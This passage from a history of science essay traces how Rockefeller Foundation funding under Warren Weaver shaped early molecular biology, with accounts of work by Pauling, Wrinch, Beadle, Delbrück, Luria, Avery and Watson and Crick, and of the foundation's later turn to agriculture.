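Pauling got everything he asked for. In the award letter, Weaver (1934) reminded him of the foundation's interest in biology and medicine, and added that Caltech's contribution would let him spend more of the foundation's money on "substances of fundamental biological importance." Weaver made it clear what kind of molecule he was paying for, but did not tell Pauling which one to study. A month later, Pauling (1935) reported in *Letter from Linus Pauling to Warren Weaver* that he had started the hemoglobin experiments and was having trouble finding pure materials.

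Hemoglobin contains four hemes, flat groups of atoms with iron at the center, and each can hold one oxygen molecule. Once one heme has bound oxygen, the others bind it more easily. Pauling tried to work out from this how the hemes were arranged. He supposed that they sat at the corners of a square and that each affected only its two neighbors. Let p be the oxygen pressure, K the readiness of a lone heme to bind oxygen, and α the factor by which an oxygen on one heme strengthens binding on its neighbor. The relative numbers of molecules carrying zero, one, two, three and four oxygens are then the five terms of this sum:

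1 + 4Kp + (4α + 2)K²p² + 4α²K³p³ + α⁴K⁴p⁴

Two oxygens can occupy neighboring corners in four ways, each of which gains a factor of α, or opposite corners in two ways, which add no factor. A full square has four neighboring pairs, so its term contains α⁴. If α is 10, the interaction makes full molecules 10,000 times more common relative to empty ones, which is why hemoglobin tends to fill up or empty out.

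Pauling needed only two constants, K and α, to fit measurements of how much oxygen hemoglobin holds at each pressure. *A retrospective on statistical mechanical models for hemoglobin allostery* suggests that his 1935 paper was the first to connect a protein's function with its structure. The good fit did not prove the arrangement of hemes he had assumed, and X-ray studies later showed that the hemes are too far apart to affect one another directly. In 1936 Pauling and Charles Coryell found that a magnet attracts hemoglobin without oxygen and weakly repels it with oxygen. Binding oxygen therefore rearranges the electrons around the iron, a result Pauling's knowledge of chemical bonds had prepared him to find.

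In *Letter from Linus Pauling to Warren Weaver*, Pauling (1944) proposed hiring perhaps twenty more full-time assistants after the war to help determine protein structures. He explained that Caltech had the equipment but too few people to analyze the diffraction patterns, and suggested that work which would otherwise take twenty years could be done in three. His best-known result was the alpha-helix, a coil that occurs in many proteins. He found it in 1948 by a different method, folding a chain of amino acids drawn on paper until the atoms fitted together. He relied on bond lengths and angles that Robert Corey and others at Caltech had measured in small molecules.

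The National Academy of Sciences (2024) ranks the alpha-helix and the beta-sheet, two common protein folds, among Linus Pauling's main achievements, along with the first identification of a molecular disease, sickle-cell anemia. In 1949 his group used electrophoresis to show that patients' hemoglobin carries a different electric charge from normal hemoglobin.

Pauling is probably the best example of a scientist whose direction the program changed. He had been a foundation grantee for four years when Weaver tied further support to biology, and he responded within days. However, he had begun to think about hemoglobin before the three-year grant started in July 1935, and he worked near Morgan's biologists. In the same week as Weaver's offer, according to Kohler, Simon Flexner warned about scientists drifting toward favored subjects. Flexner was right that the money could cause this, but in Pauling's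 case the drift was good for biology, and Pauling kept working on proteins for decades.

### Dorothy Wrinch and the cyclol theory

Dorothy Wrinch had moved even further from her original subject. According to McMaster University's *Dorothy Wrinch*, she studied mathematics and philosophy at Cambridge, where Bertrand Russell influenced her, and first published on mathematical logic. She taught mathematics in London and Oxford. Her first paper on proteins, published in *Nature* in 1934, tried to explain the behavior of chromosomes by patterns in their proteins. Agnes Scott College records that the foundation gave her a five-year fellowship in 1935 to apply mathematics to biological problems. She had already chosen the subject, but the money let her work on it nearly full time.

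Wrinch wanted to explain how a chain of amino acids could form a compact molecule of definite size. In an ordinary protein chain, a carbon atom in one amino acid joins a nitrogen atom in the next. She proposed that carbon and nitrogen atoms in different parts of the chain could also bond, turning the chain into a flat sheet of linked rings. The sheet could then fold into a closed, hollow figure. She called the linked structure a "cyclol."

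The geometry restricted how many amino acids a closed figure could contain. In one series the number was 72n², where n is a whole number, so the smallest figure had 72 and the next had 288. In 1937 Max Bergmann and Carl Niemann, two chemists at the Rockefeller Institute, estimated from chemical analysis that egg albumin contained 288. Mary Creese calls the match an extraordinary coincidence and says Wrinch considered her theory strikingly verified. The theory also seemed to explain why Svedberg kept finding proteins of similar weights. Chemists and biologists received it well at a 1938 protein symposium at Cold Spring Harbor.

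The match was weak evidence, because the theory allowed several sizes and the chemical estimate was rough. Egg albumin actually has 385 amino acids. In 1939 Niemann, whose estimate had seemed to confirm the theory, joined Pauling in publishing a detailed attack on it. They calculated that a cyclol would be less stable than an ordinary chain by about 28 kilocalories per mole for each amino acid, so a cyclol protein with hundreds of amino acids should fall apart into chains. They also argued that the X-ray evidence Wrinch relied on did not support her structure. Wrinch (1939) answered their arguments in *The Geometrical Attack on Protein Structures*, but few protein chemists followed her for long. She was wrong that cyclol bonds held proteins together, although chemists later found such bonds in some small natural molecules, the ergot alkaloids.

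Weaver could not judge the theory himself, so he asked Pauling, another grantee, to meet Wrinch at Cornell, where Pauling was lecturing in the winter of 1937–38. Pauling sent back an unfavorable opinion. The foundation seems to have let her fellowship run to its end, but it did not build a larger project around her theory. It put much more money into Pauling's group at Caltech.

The foundation lost only one fellowship to the failure, and other scientists exposed the mistake within a few years. Relying on Pauling's judgment was still risky, because he was working on the same problem with money from the same division, and no panel of outside scientists checked his judgment. He happened to be right about cyclols, but the foundation would have had few other ways to find out if he had been wrong.

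### George Beadle, a geneticist who needed chemistry

George Beadle moved in the opposite direction, from biology toward chemistry. He had trained in maize genetics at Cornell and joined Morgan's fruit-fly geneticists at Caltech in 1931 on a National Research Council fellowship funded by the foundation. Boris Ephrussi, an embryologist from Paris, arrived in 1934 on a foundation fellowship. Both men thought it strange that geneticists knew so much about where genes were and so little about what they did. In 1935 Beadle went to Paris to study gene function with Ephrussi.

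Beadle and Ephrussi chose to study eye color in fruit flies. A fly larva carries small pads of cells that later become the adult's eyes. They learned to remove a pad from one larva and inject it into another, where it grew into an extra eye inside the abdomen. They could then see whether the eye's color depended on its own genes or on the fly around it.

For most mutants, the transplanted eye kept the color its own genes would have given it. Vermilion and cinnabar, two mutants with unusually bright red eyes, were exceptions. Either kind of eye turned the normal dark red in a normal fly, so the host must have supplied something the eye could not make. When eyes were transplanted between the two mutants, a vermilion eye became normal in a cinnabar fly, but a cinnabar eye stayed cinnabar in a vermilion fly.

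Beadle and Ephrussi explained this by supposing that the fly makes its brown pigment in steps:

starting material → substance 1 → substance 2 → brown pigment

A vermilion fly cannot make substance 1, and a cinnabar fly cannot turn substance 1 into substance 2. A vermilion eye transplanted into a cinnabar fly receives substance 1 from its host and completes the later steps itself. A cinnabar eye transplanted into a vermilion fly needs substance 2, which the host cannot make because it lacks substance 1. The two genes therefore seemed to control successive chemical reactions.

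Identifying the substances took much longer. After moving to Stanford in 1937, Beadle hired the biochemist Edward Tatum, and they spent years trying to purify the first one, but German chemists identified it before they did. Beadle then decided that he and Tatum would start with reactions that chemists already understood and look for mutations that stopped them, instead of starting with a mutation and searching for an unknown reaction.

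Beadle and Tatum used the bread mold *Neurospora*, which can grow on sugar, salts and one vitamin because it makes its other vitamins and all its amino acids. For most of its life it has only one copy of each gene, so a second, working copy cannot mask a damaged one. They exposed the mold to X-rays or ultraviolet light, crossed it with untreated mold and grew cultures from single spores on food containing many nutrients. They then moved part of each culture to food containing only sugar, salts and the one vitamin. If it stopped growing, they added one nutrient at a time until it recovered. The culture from the 299th spore grew again when they added vitamin B6.

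They also had to show that a single gene was responsible. Each mating in *Neurospora* produces sacs of eight spores. When Beadle and Tatum crossed the mutant with a normal strain, four of the eight spores in a sac grew without the vitamin and four did not, as expected if the strains differed in one gene. Their 1941 paper described three mutants, each unable to make a different vitamin or related compound. *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis* states the conclusion in its usual form, "one gene-one enzyme," and notes that Beadle and Tatum shared the 1958 Nobel Prize for this work.

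The 1941 experiments supported that conclusion only indirectly. They showed that a mutation could stop one chemical reaction, and from this Beadle and Tatum inferred that an enzyme was missing. Other researchers first demonstrated a missing enzyme in a *Neurospora* mutant in 1948. Biologists later revised the rule because some enzymes consist of several different protein chains, each of which can have its own gene.

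Foundation money helped Beadle at nearly every stage. It paid for his first fellowship and Ephrussi's, it supported Morgan's department, and the 1941 paper acknowledged a foundation grant. But Beadle's interest in chemistry probably didn't come from the foundation, since Morgan's school already expected the next advance in genetics to be chemical, and the English physician Archibald Garrod had linked inherited diseases to blocked chemical reactions decades earlier. Weaver's program made it easier for a geneticist to follow the problem into biochemistry and to spend several years on an approach that turned out to be slow.

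### Max Delbrück's move to phage

Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, had an earlier Rockefeller fellowship in 1931 and 1932, before Weaver's program began, to study with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen and Wolfgang Pauli in Zurich. According to the Online Archive of California, Bohr interested him in biology by suggesting that ideas from quantum mechanics might apply there. The foundation had paid to train a physicist, so the fellowship's contribution to his interest in biology was a lucky side effect.

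Delbrück spent the next five years in Berlin as a theorist for the physicist Lise Meitner. In *How It Was*, an oral history published in 1980, he recalls a private seminar at his mother's house for physicists whom the Nazis had pushed out of public academic life. He soon invited biologists and biochemists too. In 1935 he wrote a long paper with the geneticist Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky and the physicist Karl Zimmer on how radiation causes mutations, and they concluded that genes were fairly stable large molecules. Delbrück called this work "black market research" because his job was to advise Meitner on physics.

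The foundation approached Delbrück with a fellowship that the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) describe as "unsolicited." An officer from its Paris office came to see what former fellows were doing, noticed that Delbrück was reading a book on population genetics, and suggested that he study the subject in London. Delbrück preferred to learn fruit-fly genetics at Caltech, and the officer agreed at once. Delbrück had good reason to leave Germany, since he had twice attended a Nazi indoctrination camp for prospective lecturers without convincing the organizers that he was politically mature.

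Delbrück struggled with fruit-fly genetics. He found the papers Morgan's colleagues gave him so full of specialized terms that he could hardly read them. Then he missed a seminar by Emory Ellis, a Caltech researcher studying phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and went to ask him about it afterward. Ellis had taught himself the techniques with an oven, some glass pipettes and dishes, and a liter of Los Angeles sewage in which he found his phage. A virus particle placed on a layer of bacteria would multiply overnight and leave a clear hole about a millimeter wide. By counting the holes, Ellis could count particles far too small to see. Delbrück compared this to doing simple experiments on "something like atoms in biology" and joined Ellis.

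The foundation let Delbrück keep his fellowship when he switched to phage, although its officer had suggested population genetics and Delbrück himself had come to work on fruit flies. Ellis, by contrast, returned to tumors in mice after about a year, apparently because his own fellowship required him to study cancer.

The foundation renewed Delbrück's fellowship in 1938. When it ran out the following year, war had begun, he could not easily go home, and Morgan did not offer him a job. He lived for several months on money borrowed from friends. The foundation then told him about a physics post at Vanderbilt University and paid half of the $2,500 salary. In return, Vanderbilt agreed to leave half his time free for research. The foundation's share, $1,250 a year, was less than a twentieth of the price of the Wisconsin ultracentrifuge.

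### The Luria–Delbrück experiment

According to Genes to Genomes, Salvador Luria, an Italian doctor, read about Delbrück's 1935 theory of the gene while studying radiology and physics in Rome. The two met in the United States in December 1940 and began to work together on phage.

Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück wanted to know why a few bacteria survive when phage, a virus that infects bacteria, kills the rest. The survivors' descendants are resistant too, so the change is hereditary. Contact with the virus might have made a few bacteria resistant, or mutations might already have done so before the virus was added. Biologists could not check directly, because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to add phage and see whether it lived.

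Luria kept getting different numbers of survivors from one culture to the next and at first thought his experiments were at fault. In February 1943, at a faculty dance at Indiana University, he watched a colleague lose repeatedly at a slot machine and then win a jackpot, and realized that mutation would produce the same uneven results. If a culture grows from one bacterium through ten doublings, a cell that mutates after the second doubling leaves 256 resistant descendants, while one that mutates after the eighth leaves only four. Most cultures will have few or no resistant bacteria, and an occasional culture with an early mutation will have many.

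If contact with the virus causes resistance, each bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, whatever happened to its relatives, so there should be no jackpots. The number of survivors should follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare independent events, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is about equal to the mean.

In his introduction to a reprint of Luria and Delbrück's *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943), Robert Robbins gives the example of 64 bacteria in eight groups of eight. Twelve are resistant, and they belong to two families, one of eight and one of four.

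| How the bacteria are grouped | Resistant bacteria in each group | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed at random | 2, 4, 0, 2, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kept with their relatives | 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 7.75 |

The mean is the same because there are 12 resistant bacteria either way. When relatives stay together, each of the six empty groups differs from the mean by 1.5 and contributes 2.25 to the sum of squares. The group of eight contributes 42.25 and the group of four contributes 6.25. The total is 62, and dividing by eight gives a variance of 7.75.

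In the real experiment, Luria grew many small cultures separately, so that each contained its own families of bacteria, and then added phage. For comparison, he took ten samples from a single large culture, where the families had mixed. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, report that the number of resistant bacteria had variances of 15, 27 and 3.8 in three sets of samples from mixed cultures. In the separate cultures, the variances ranged from 40.8 to 3,498. Many separate cultures had no resistant bacteria and a few had hundreds, so the mutations must have happened before Luria added the phage.

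Delbrück worked out the mathematics, which also gave a way to measure the mutation rate. If a culture has m mutations on average, the fraction of cultures with none should be:

p₀ = e⁻ᵐ

If 30 out of 100 cultures have no resistant bacteria, for example, the average number of mutations per culture is about 1.2. If each culture has grown from a very small start to 200 million bacteria, the mutation rate is 1.2 divided by 200 million, or about six mutations per billion new bacteria. The average rate in Luria and Delbrück's experiments was about 2.45 × 10⁻⁸, or one mutation in roughly 40 million cell divisions. Geneticists could now study mutations in bacteria, which divide several times in an afternoon.

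Luria and Delbrück were careful about how far their result applied, writing that "it remains to be seen whether or not this is the general rule." Greenspan and Kukan explain that this caution was wise because around half of bacteria have CRISPR-Cas, a defense system that can record an encounter with a virus and pass on the protection. The strain Luria used happened to lack a working version, and the results might otherwise have been harder to interpret.

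In a footnote to their 1943 paper, Luria and Delbrück credited the theory to Delbrück and the experiments to Luria. They also acknowledged grants from the Rockefeller Foundation and the Dazian Foundation for Medical Research. The experiment used dishes, bacteria and arithmetic, and almost none of the expensive machines that Weaver had promoted. Its method of reasoning about random events came from physics.

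Delbrück wrote to Weaver in 1967 that without the foundation's encouragement in 1937 and its support until the mid-1940s, "I would hardly have been able to make my contributions to biology." Rees considers this one of the most persuasive testimonials from a grantee, though she warns that such comments are hard to assess. Delbrück was writing to his former patron thirty years later and had reason to be generous, but his career supports his claim. He was already interested in genes in 1937, but the foundation got him out of Germany, let him encounter phage, and helped find him a job when he had none. He might have reached biology some other way, but it is hard to see how he would have been running phage experiments in America by 1943 without the foundation's help.

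Wrinch and Delbrück were both theorists from outside biology, and each had a bold idea about large molecules that the foundation paid them to develop. Foundation officers probably could not have predicted which of them would succeed. A large difference was that Delbrück found a system in which he could test an idea overnight, while Wrinch needed detailed protein structures to test hers, which crystallographers could not provide for another twenty years.

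### Scientists who fled Nazi Germany and its allies

The foundation gave Delbrück, who was not Jewish and had not lost his post, an ordinary fellowship and required a guarantee that he could return to his job in Berlin. From 1933 it helped scientists dismissed by the Nazis through a separate program for displaced scholars. The program usually paid part of a scholar's salary if a university provided a post and the rest of the money. This reassured universities that could barely afford their own staff during the Depression, but it favored people with established reputations over unknown young scientists. Thomas Appleget, a foundation officer, counted 303 scholars helped by 1945, at a cost of about $1.4 million. About a quarter were natural scientists, and most of those did not work on biology.

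Hans Krebs, whose work was important to Weaver's field, lost his post at Freiburg in 1933 and moved to Cambridge with foundation support. He was already a biochemist and had worked out how the liver makes urea, so the money allowed him to continue in his own subject. In 1937, at Sheffield, he described the cycle of reactions by which cells get much of their energy from food.

Luria, who was Jewish, left Italy for Paris after the Fascist government passed its racial laws in 1938, and fled again when the Germans invaded France. He had already begun studying phage when he reached New York in 1940. The physicist Enrico Fermi, who knew him from Rome, helped him get foundation support at Columbia University. According to *Luria, Salvador Edward (Salvatore)*, the geneticists Milislav Demerec and Hermann Muller then helped him win a Guggenheim fellowship in 1942 and eventually a permanent post.

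Rheinberger notes that many founders of molecular biology were émigrés, including Luria, Delbrück, the biochemists Erwin Chargaff and Severo Ochoa, and the crystallographer Max Perutz. He calls the result "compulsory internationalism." The foundation did not cause this migration and supported only some of the émigrés, but a scientist's ability to continue could depend on a small grant. Perutz had left Vienna for Cambridge in 1936 to study crystals, living on money from his family. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, his family lost its business and became refugees. From January 1939 a foundation grant paid him as Lawrence Bragg's research assistant, and he continued his X-ray study of hemoglobin.

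## Who paid for the discoveries of 1944–1961, and why the foundation left

Perutz was still working on hemoglobin in 1953 when James Watson and Francis Crick, members of his Cambridge group, found the structure of DNA. By then the group's main funder was the Medical Research Council, a British government body. Between 1944 and 1961, biologists learned that genes consist of DNA, saw how DNA could copy itself and deciphered the first word of the genetic code. The foundation was not the main funder of any of these discoveries, although it had helped many of the scientists earlier in their careers.

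### Avery's pneumonia research

Oswald Avery was a doctor at the hospital of the Rockefeller Institute, which was separate from the foundation. From 1913 he studied the pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Dangerous strains have a sugary capsule that protects them from the body's immune cells. In 1928 the British researcher Fred Griffith injected mice with harmless living bacteria that had no capsules, together with heat-killed dangerous bacteria of another type. Many of the mice died, and their blood contained living bacteria with the dead type's capsule. Something from the dead cells had altered the living ones, which passed the change on to their descendants.

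Avery at first refused to believe this, according to Rockefeller University's *In Celebration of the 50th Anniversary* (1994), because his research depended on the types being distinct. Two members of his own laboratory confirmed the result, and one of them, Lionel Alloway, produced the change in a test tube with a cell-free extract. Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty then tried to identify the substance in the extract that caused the change.

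They worked with a strain that had lost its Type II capsule and added extract from Type III bacteria. Such strains sometimes recover their capsules on their own, but always of the original type, so if Type III capsules appeared, the extract must have caused the change. Enzymes that break down DNA stopped the purified extract from working, but enzymes that break down proteins or RNA did not. The substance worked even at one part in 600 million. In 1944 the three men concluded that it was DNA, though they could not say how DNA carried specific information. Skeptics could still suspect that a trace of protein in the extract was responsible.

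The Institute paid for most of this work. McCarty did part of it as a medical fellow of the National Research Council, whose fellowships the foundation had long supported, so some foundation money probably helped pay for the experiment. But that money was for medicine, outside Weaver's program. Avery had worked for more than twenty years under Simon Flexner, who let his department heads choose their own problems. Flexner had argued against Weaver's kind of planning in 1934, and the discovery supports his side of that argument.

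Avery's work might have been hard to replace. *A Speculative History of DNA* (2016) imagines what would have happened if Avery had died in 1934, and finds no competitors able to take the same approach, though his brother or a close colleague might have continued it. Avery's result led the biochemist Erwin Chargaff to study DNA. Chargaff found that the proportions of the four bases differ between species, which ruled out the idea that they repeat in a fixed order. He also found that the amount of adenine always matches that of thymine, and the amount of guanine matches that of cytosine.

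### The Hershey–Chase experiment

In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase tested the role of DNA in phage. According to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, their method relied on a chemical difference between the phage's protein, which contains sulfur but no phosphorus, and its DNA, which contains phosphorus but no sulfur. They grew phage with radioactive sulfur or phosphorus, let it infect bacteria, and then used a kitchen blender to tear off whatever remained on the outside of the cells.

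Most of the phosphorus had entered the bacteria, which went on to produce new phage, while most of the sulfur came off in the blender. But about a fifth of the sulfur stayed with the bacteria. Better evidence came from the next generation of phage, which contained about 30 percent of the parents' phosphorus but less than 1 percent of their sulfur.

Hershey worked at Cold Spring Harbor for the Carnegie Institution of Washington, another private philanthropy. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid part of the cost, and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied the isotopes. Hershey was connected to Weaver's program mainly through Max Delbrück, who had worked with him since 1943 and started a summer course on phage at Cold Spring Harbor in 1945.

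### The double helix

Watson and Crick showed that DNA consists of two chains wound around each other, with the bases facing inward. Adenine pairs with thymine and guanine with cytosine, which explained Chargaff's ratios. The two kinds of pair have the same width, so the bases can come in any order along a chain without distorting the helix. The pairing also means that the sequence of one chain determines the sequence of the other. Watson and Crick wrote that this "immediately suggests a possible copying mechanism."

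In the Rockefeller Foundation's 1958 report, Weaver estimated how much information this structure could hold. Each position on the chain can have any of four bases, so specifying the base takes two yes-or-no answers. He put the number of base pairs in a chromosome at about 100 million, so specifying them all would take about 200 million answers, roughly the information in a thousand large textbooks.

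Crick was on the staff of the Medical Research Council's unit in the Cavendish physics laboratory. Watson had a fellowship from the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that raised money to fight polio. Crick and Watson acknowledged the fellowship in *The Complementary Structure of Deoxyribonucleic Acid* (1954), their fuller account of the model. The charity had some reason to support Watson, since polio is a viral disease and he had trained on phage under Salvador Luria, but it could hardly have expected his work to lead to the structure of the gene.

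CSPO calls the foundation the "main initial funder" of the Cambridge laboratory. That is fair for the early years, since the foundation paid Perutz from 1939. But the Medical Research Council set up the unit in 1947 and was the main funder when Watson and Crick built their model.

The foundation was more directly connected with King's College London, where Rosalind Franklin, Raymond Gosling and Maurice Wilkins took the X-ray photographs that Watson and Crick relied on. In March 1947 the Medical Research Council had approved a biophysics unit there under the physicist John Randall, and the foundation's money let the unit work on a larger scale. King's College London's *Annual Report* (1951) describes a further foundation grant of £13,000 over four years, or about $9,000 a year at the exchange rate then. Part of it was to support a distinguished visiting scientist for three of those years.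 Franklin came to King's on a fellowship from the manufacturer Turner & Newall.

Other people the foundation had supported also contributed. William Astbury and Florence Bell at Leeds took early X-ray photographs of DNA in the 1930s and found a spacing of about 3.3 angstroms along the fiber, close to the distance between neighboring bases in the final model. Jerry Donohue, a chemist from Linus Pauling's group at Caltech who was sharing an office with Watson and Crick, told Watson that the textbooks showed the wrong chemical form of some of the bases. In the textbook form, the correct pairs would not fit together.

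Pauling's group at Caltech, which had received far more from the foundation than either British laboratory, was also working on the structure of DNA. In February 1953 it published an incorrect model with three chains.

### Messenger RNA and the first code word

Biologists knew by the late 1950s that cells build proteins on small particles called ribosomes, but not whether each ribosome carried permanent instructions for one protein or could read whatever instructions it received. Rheinberger traces the answer to several international collaborations: Jacques Monod, François Jacob and Arthur Pardee in Paris; Jacob, Sydney Brenner and Matthew Meselson at Caltech; and François Gros and Watson at Harvard.

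At Caltech, Brenner and his colleagues grew bacteria on heavy isotopes to make their ribosomes dense. They then infected the bacteria with phage and moved them to food with ordinary, lighter isotopes. If the phage needed its own ribosomes, the cells would have to make new, light ones. Instead, new RNA copied from the phage attached to the old, heavy ribosomes. The cell therefore sends instructions from its DNA in short-lived RNA copies, and a ribosome can read any of them. *Lessons from bacteriophages part 1* (Asija and Teschke, 2018) lists this among the basic discoveries biologists made with phage.

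No single organization paid for all of this work. The Medical Research Council employed Brenner, and the US National Science Foundation helped fund the Paris laboratory and Pardee's visit. The Rockefeller Foundation had paid for Monod to visit Caltech in 1936, and it had supported the biology department there since Thomas Hunt Morgan's time.

In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei broke open bacteria to make an extract that could build protein without living cells. They gave it artificial RNA that contained only one base, uracil. Using radioactively labeled amino acids, they found that the extract joined only phenylalanine into a chain, at hundreds of times the normal rate. This showed that a run of uracils codes for phenylalanine.

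The experiment did not show how many bases make up a word, but Crick, Brenner and two colleagues worked that out the same year with mutant phage. Adding one or two bases usually ruined a gene, but adding three close together often restored it, as expected if cells read the bases in threes. The first known word was therefore three uracils. Nirenberg was on the staff of the NIH, and Matthaei was visiting on a NATO fellowship. They used tracers and centrifuges that the foundation had helped to spread, but by 1961 these were ordinary equipment.

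| Discovery | Workplace | Main funder | Link to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes consist of DNA, 1944 | Rockefeller Institute, New York | The Institute | No direct link; McCarty's fellowship was in medicine |
| Phage DNA enters bacteria, 1952 | Cold Spring Harbor, New York | Carnegie Institution, with NIH help | Hershey's work with Delbrück |
| Double helix, 1953 | Cambridge | Medical Research Council; polio charity for Watson | Perutz's grant from 1939; Astbury and Donohue's contributions |
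| X-ray evidence for the helix, 1951–53 | King's College London | Medical Research Council | Foundation grants to Randall's unit |
| Messenger RNA, 1961 | Paris, Caltech and Harvard | Several, many of them public | Monod's early fellowship; support for Caltech biology |
| First code word, 1961 | NIH, Maryland | NIH | No direct link |

### What else brought physicists into biology

Physicists had reasons to take up biology that had little to do with Weaver. In August 1932 Niels Bohr gave a lecture in Copenhagen called "Light and Life." An electron can behave as a wave or as a particle, depending on the experiment, and no single experiment shows both fully. Bohr suggested that biology might have a similar limit, since measuring the position of every atom in an animal would kill it. If so, life might be a basic fact that physicists could not derive from chemistry.

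Unlike Weaver, who relied on existing physical methods, Bohr thought biology might need new principles. Delbrück was in the audience when Bohr suggested this, and he hoped to find a limit to what existing physics could explain by studying genes. He never found one, and the double helix explained how genes could copy themselves with ordinary chemistry. Bohr's suggestion was probably wrong, but it drew Delbrück to a very good problem.

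The physicist Erwin Schrödinger reached far more people with his short book *What Is Life?* (1944). He noted that in a group of n atoms moving at random, fluctuations are typically around √n. One estimate put a gene at about 1,000 atoms, so its fluctuations would be around 32 atoms, or about 3 percent. That would make the gene too unreliable to be inherited almost unchanged for centuries, as genes are in families. Schrödinger concluded that a gene must be a molecule, with its atoms held in place by quantum forces, and that a mutation is a jump from one stable arrangement to another. He took much of this from the 1935 paper by Delbrück and his colleagues in Berlin.

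Schrödinger then argued that a small molecule could hold a great deal of information if its parts did not simply repeat. Morse code has only two signs, but groups of up to four give 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 letters. More signs and longer groups give an enormous number of combinations. He called the arrangement in the chromosomes a "code-script."

In August 1953 Crick wrote to Schrödinger that *What Is Life?* had influenced both him and Watson. Crick wrote this within months of the discovery, so it is better evidence than most later recollections. The evidence that the book influenced Randall is weaker, since King's College London says only that he was "perhaps influenced" by it. The book also cannot explain why Pauling, Delbrück, Luria, Astbury or Perutz turned to biology in the 1930s, because it was published in 1944.

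Some physicists also wanted to leave nuclear research after the atomic bomb. Wilkins had worked on separating uranium isotopes in California and was unhappy about how the bomb was used. Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, switched to biology after the war, and Rheinberger describes him spreading the new ideas on his constant travels. But Crick had spent the war designing naval mines and Randall had worked on radar, so neither was leaving nuclear research. Unease about the bomb may explain why some physicists left the field, but they also needed a reason to choose biology and someone to pay them.

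### Government money after the war

Governments increasingly paid the scientists. During the Depression, Weaver had defended physics to a public that blamed it for unemployment. After radar and the atomic bomb, governments trusted physicists with large sums, and Randall could set up a biophysics unit with public money. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's 1958 report, American biologists could now apply to the NIH, the National Science Foundation, the Atomic Energy Commission, the armed services and agencies concerned with particular diseases. The NIH alone increased its grants to outside scientists from about $4 million in 1947 to more than $100 million in 1957, whereas Weaver's division had begun with about $2 million a year.

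The National Science Foundation started much smaller. In the year to June 1952 it made 96 grants worth $1,073,975 across all the sciences, according to its *Support of Basic Research in the Sciences* (1952). The grants averaged about $5,800 a year and ran for nearly two years. Weaver's early project grants had averaged $6,700 a year for three years, when a dollar bought about twice as much. The new agency's grants were very like his in form, though less generous. It also used his name for the field, listing "molecular biology" among the headings for its biological grants in its *Research Support Program* (1952).

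### Why the foundation moved to agriculture

In 1951 Weaver proposed moving the foundation's money from molecular biology to other purposes. The Rockefeller Archive Center calls him the architect of this exit and says he urged the foundation to apply molecular biology to plant breeding to help end hunger. CSPO adds that federal money had replaced the foundation's "against his advice and fervent desire." These accounts are compatible, since Weaver may have disliked the government's dominance of basic medical research and still concluded that, once that dominance was established, the foundation's grants made less difference. In 1933 he had wanted to fund only progress that would not otherwise happen within a reasonable time, and American biology no longer met that condition as easily.

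The foundation already had experience with agriculture. Its work on food crops had begun in Mexico during the war and spread to Colombia, Chile and India. According to the Archive Center, the foundation put agriculture under the natural sciences, rather than health or the social sciences, because agriculture drew on biological research. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1950* lists Weaver as director for the natural sciences and J. George Harrar as director of agricultural programs. By the *Annual Report 1951*, Weaver headed a single division of natural sciences and agriculture, with Harrar as his deputy.

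Weaver's biology grants had gone to scientists employed by universities and other institutions, but in agriculture the foundation employed many of the scientists itself. Its staff in Mexico in 1958 included Norman Borlaug, a plant pathologist who later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on wheat. The staff bred better crops and trained local scientists, and the host country was supposed to eventually take over the work.

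The foundation also kept making research grants. In 1957 these grants took 41 percent of its agricultural budget, slightly more than field operations did, and paid for work in subjects such as plant genetics and biochemistry. Weaver noted that much of the money he classified under agriculture and virus research was really supporting modern experimental biology.

### What ended in 1951

The Archive Center dates the program from 1933 to 1951. But in the 1958 report the foundation's president, Dean Rusk, wrote that its emphasis on the life sciences "continues," and Weaver wrote that the foundation had followed the 1933 program "ever since."

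The disagreement is mostly about what counts as the program. Weaver included agriculture, general support for science, and research on viruses. In the same report, he wrote that the foundation had reduced its project grants for biology in the United States from about 1951. The Archive Center's date marks this reduction, which began a gradual withdrawal from ordinary grants to American biologists two years before the discovery of the double helix.

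The Rockefeller Foundation continued to support experimental biology for years. Its *Annual Report 1953* (1953) has a section on the field that covers genetics, and the corresponding section of its *Annual Report 1954* (1954) has headings for biochemistry and biophysics. Outside the United States, King's College London's *Annual Report* (1957) records a new electron microscope bought with a special foundation grant of $30,000. By 1958 the foundation had put biology and medical research under one director, Robert Morison, which largely reversed the separation of 1937.

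Weaver also tried to soften the withdrawal in America. The foundation made about half a dozen large "definitive final grants" to groups it had long supported. As a lasting part of its work, it also gave a larger number of flexible grants to outstanding scientists for five or seven years. Recipients did not have to say in advance how they would spend the money, and in any one year they could draw up to about 50 percent more than the annual average. A scientist with a five-year grant of $100,000, for example, could spend $30,000 in one year and less in another.

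These grants suited scientists who could get federal money but often had to wait for it. In an internal memorandum of 1953, quoted in the 1958 report, the foundation explained that a laboratory head might need to promise a young researcher next year's salary months before a short-term grant came through. A flexible grant let him make the promise, even if another funder eventually paid. In the 1930s Weaver had used project grants to steer scientists toward particular problems. Now that the government was paying for most projects, he thought the foundation could help more by leaving good scientists free to choose their own.

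The foundation returned to molecular biology in 1984, when it started a program to apply the new genetics to rice. Nobody had yet made a DNA map of the plant, and researchers completed one by 1988. By the time the program ended in 2000, more than 700 scientists from about 30 countries had taken part.

### The first institutes

While the foundation was withdrawing, molecular biology was still a loose network of groups. Rheinberger lists the main postwar groups as Delbrück's phage workers at Caltech and Cold Spring Harbor, Perutz's group in Cambridge and Monod's in Paris, with others in Geneva and Brussels. They used different techniques and organisms, and their members visited one another often. But in the early 1950s the US government, for political reasons, stopped Pauling from traveling to Europe and refused Monod a visa.

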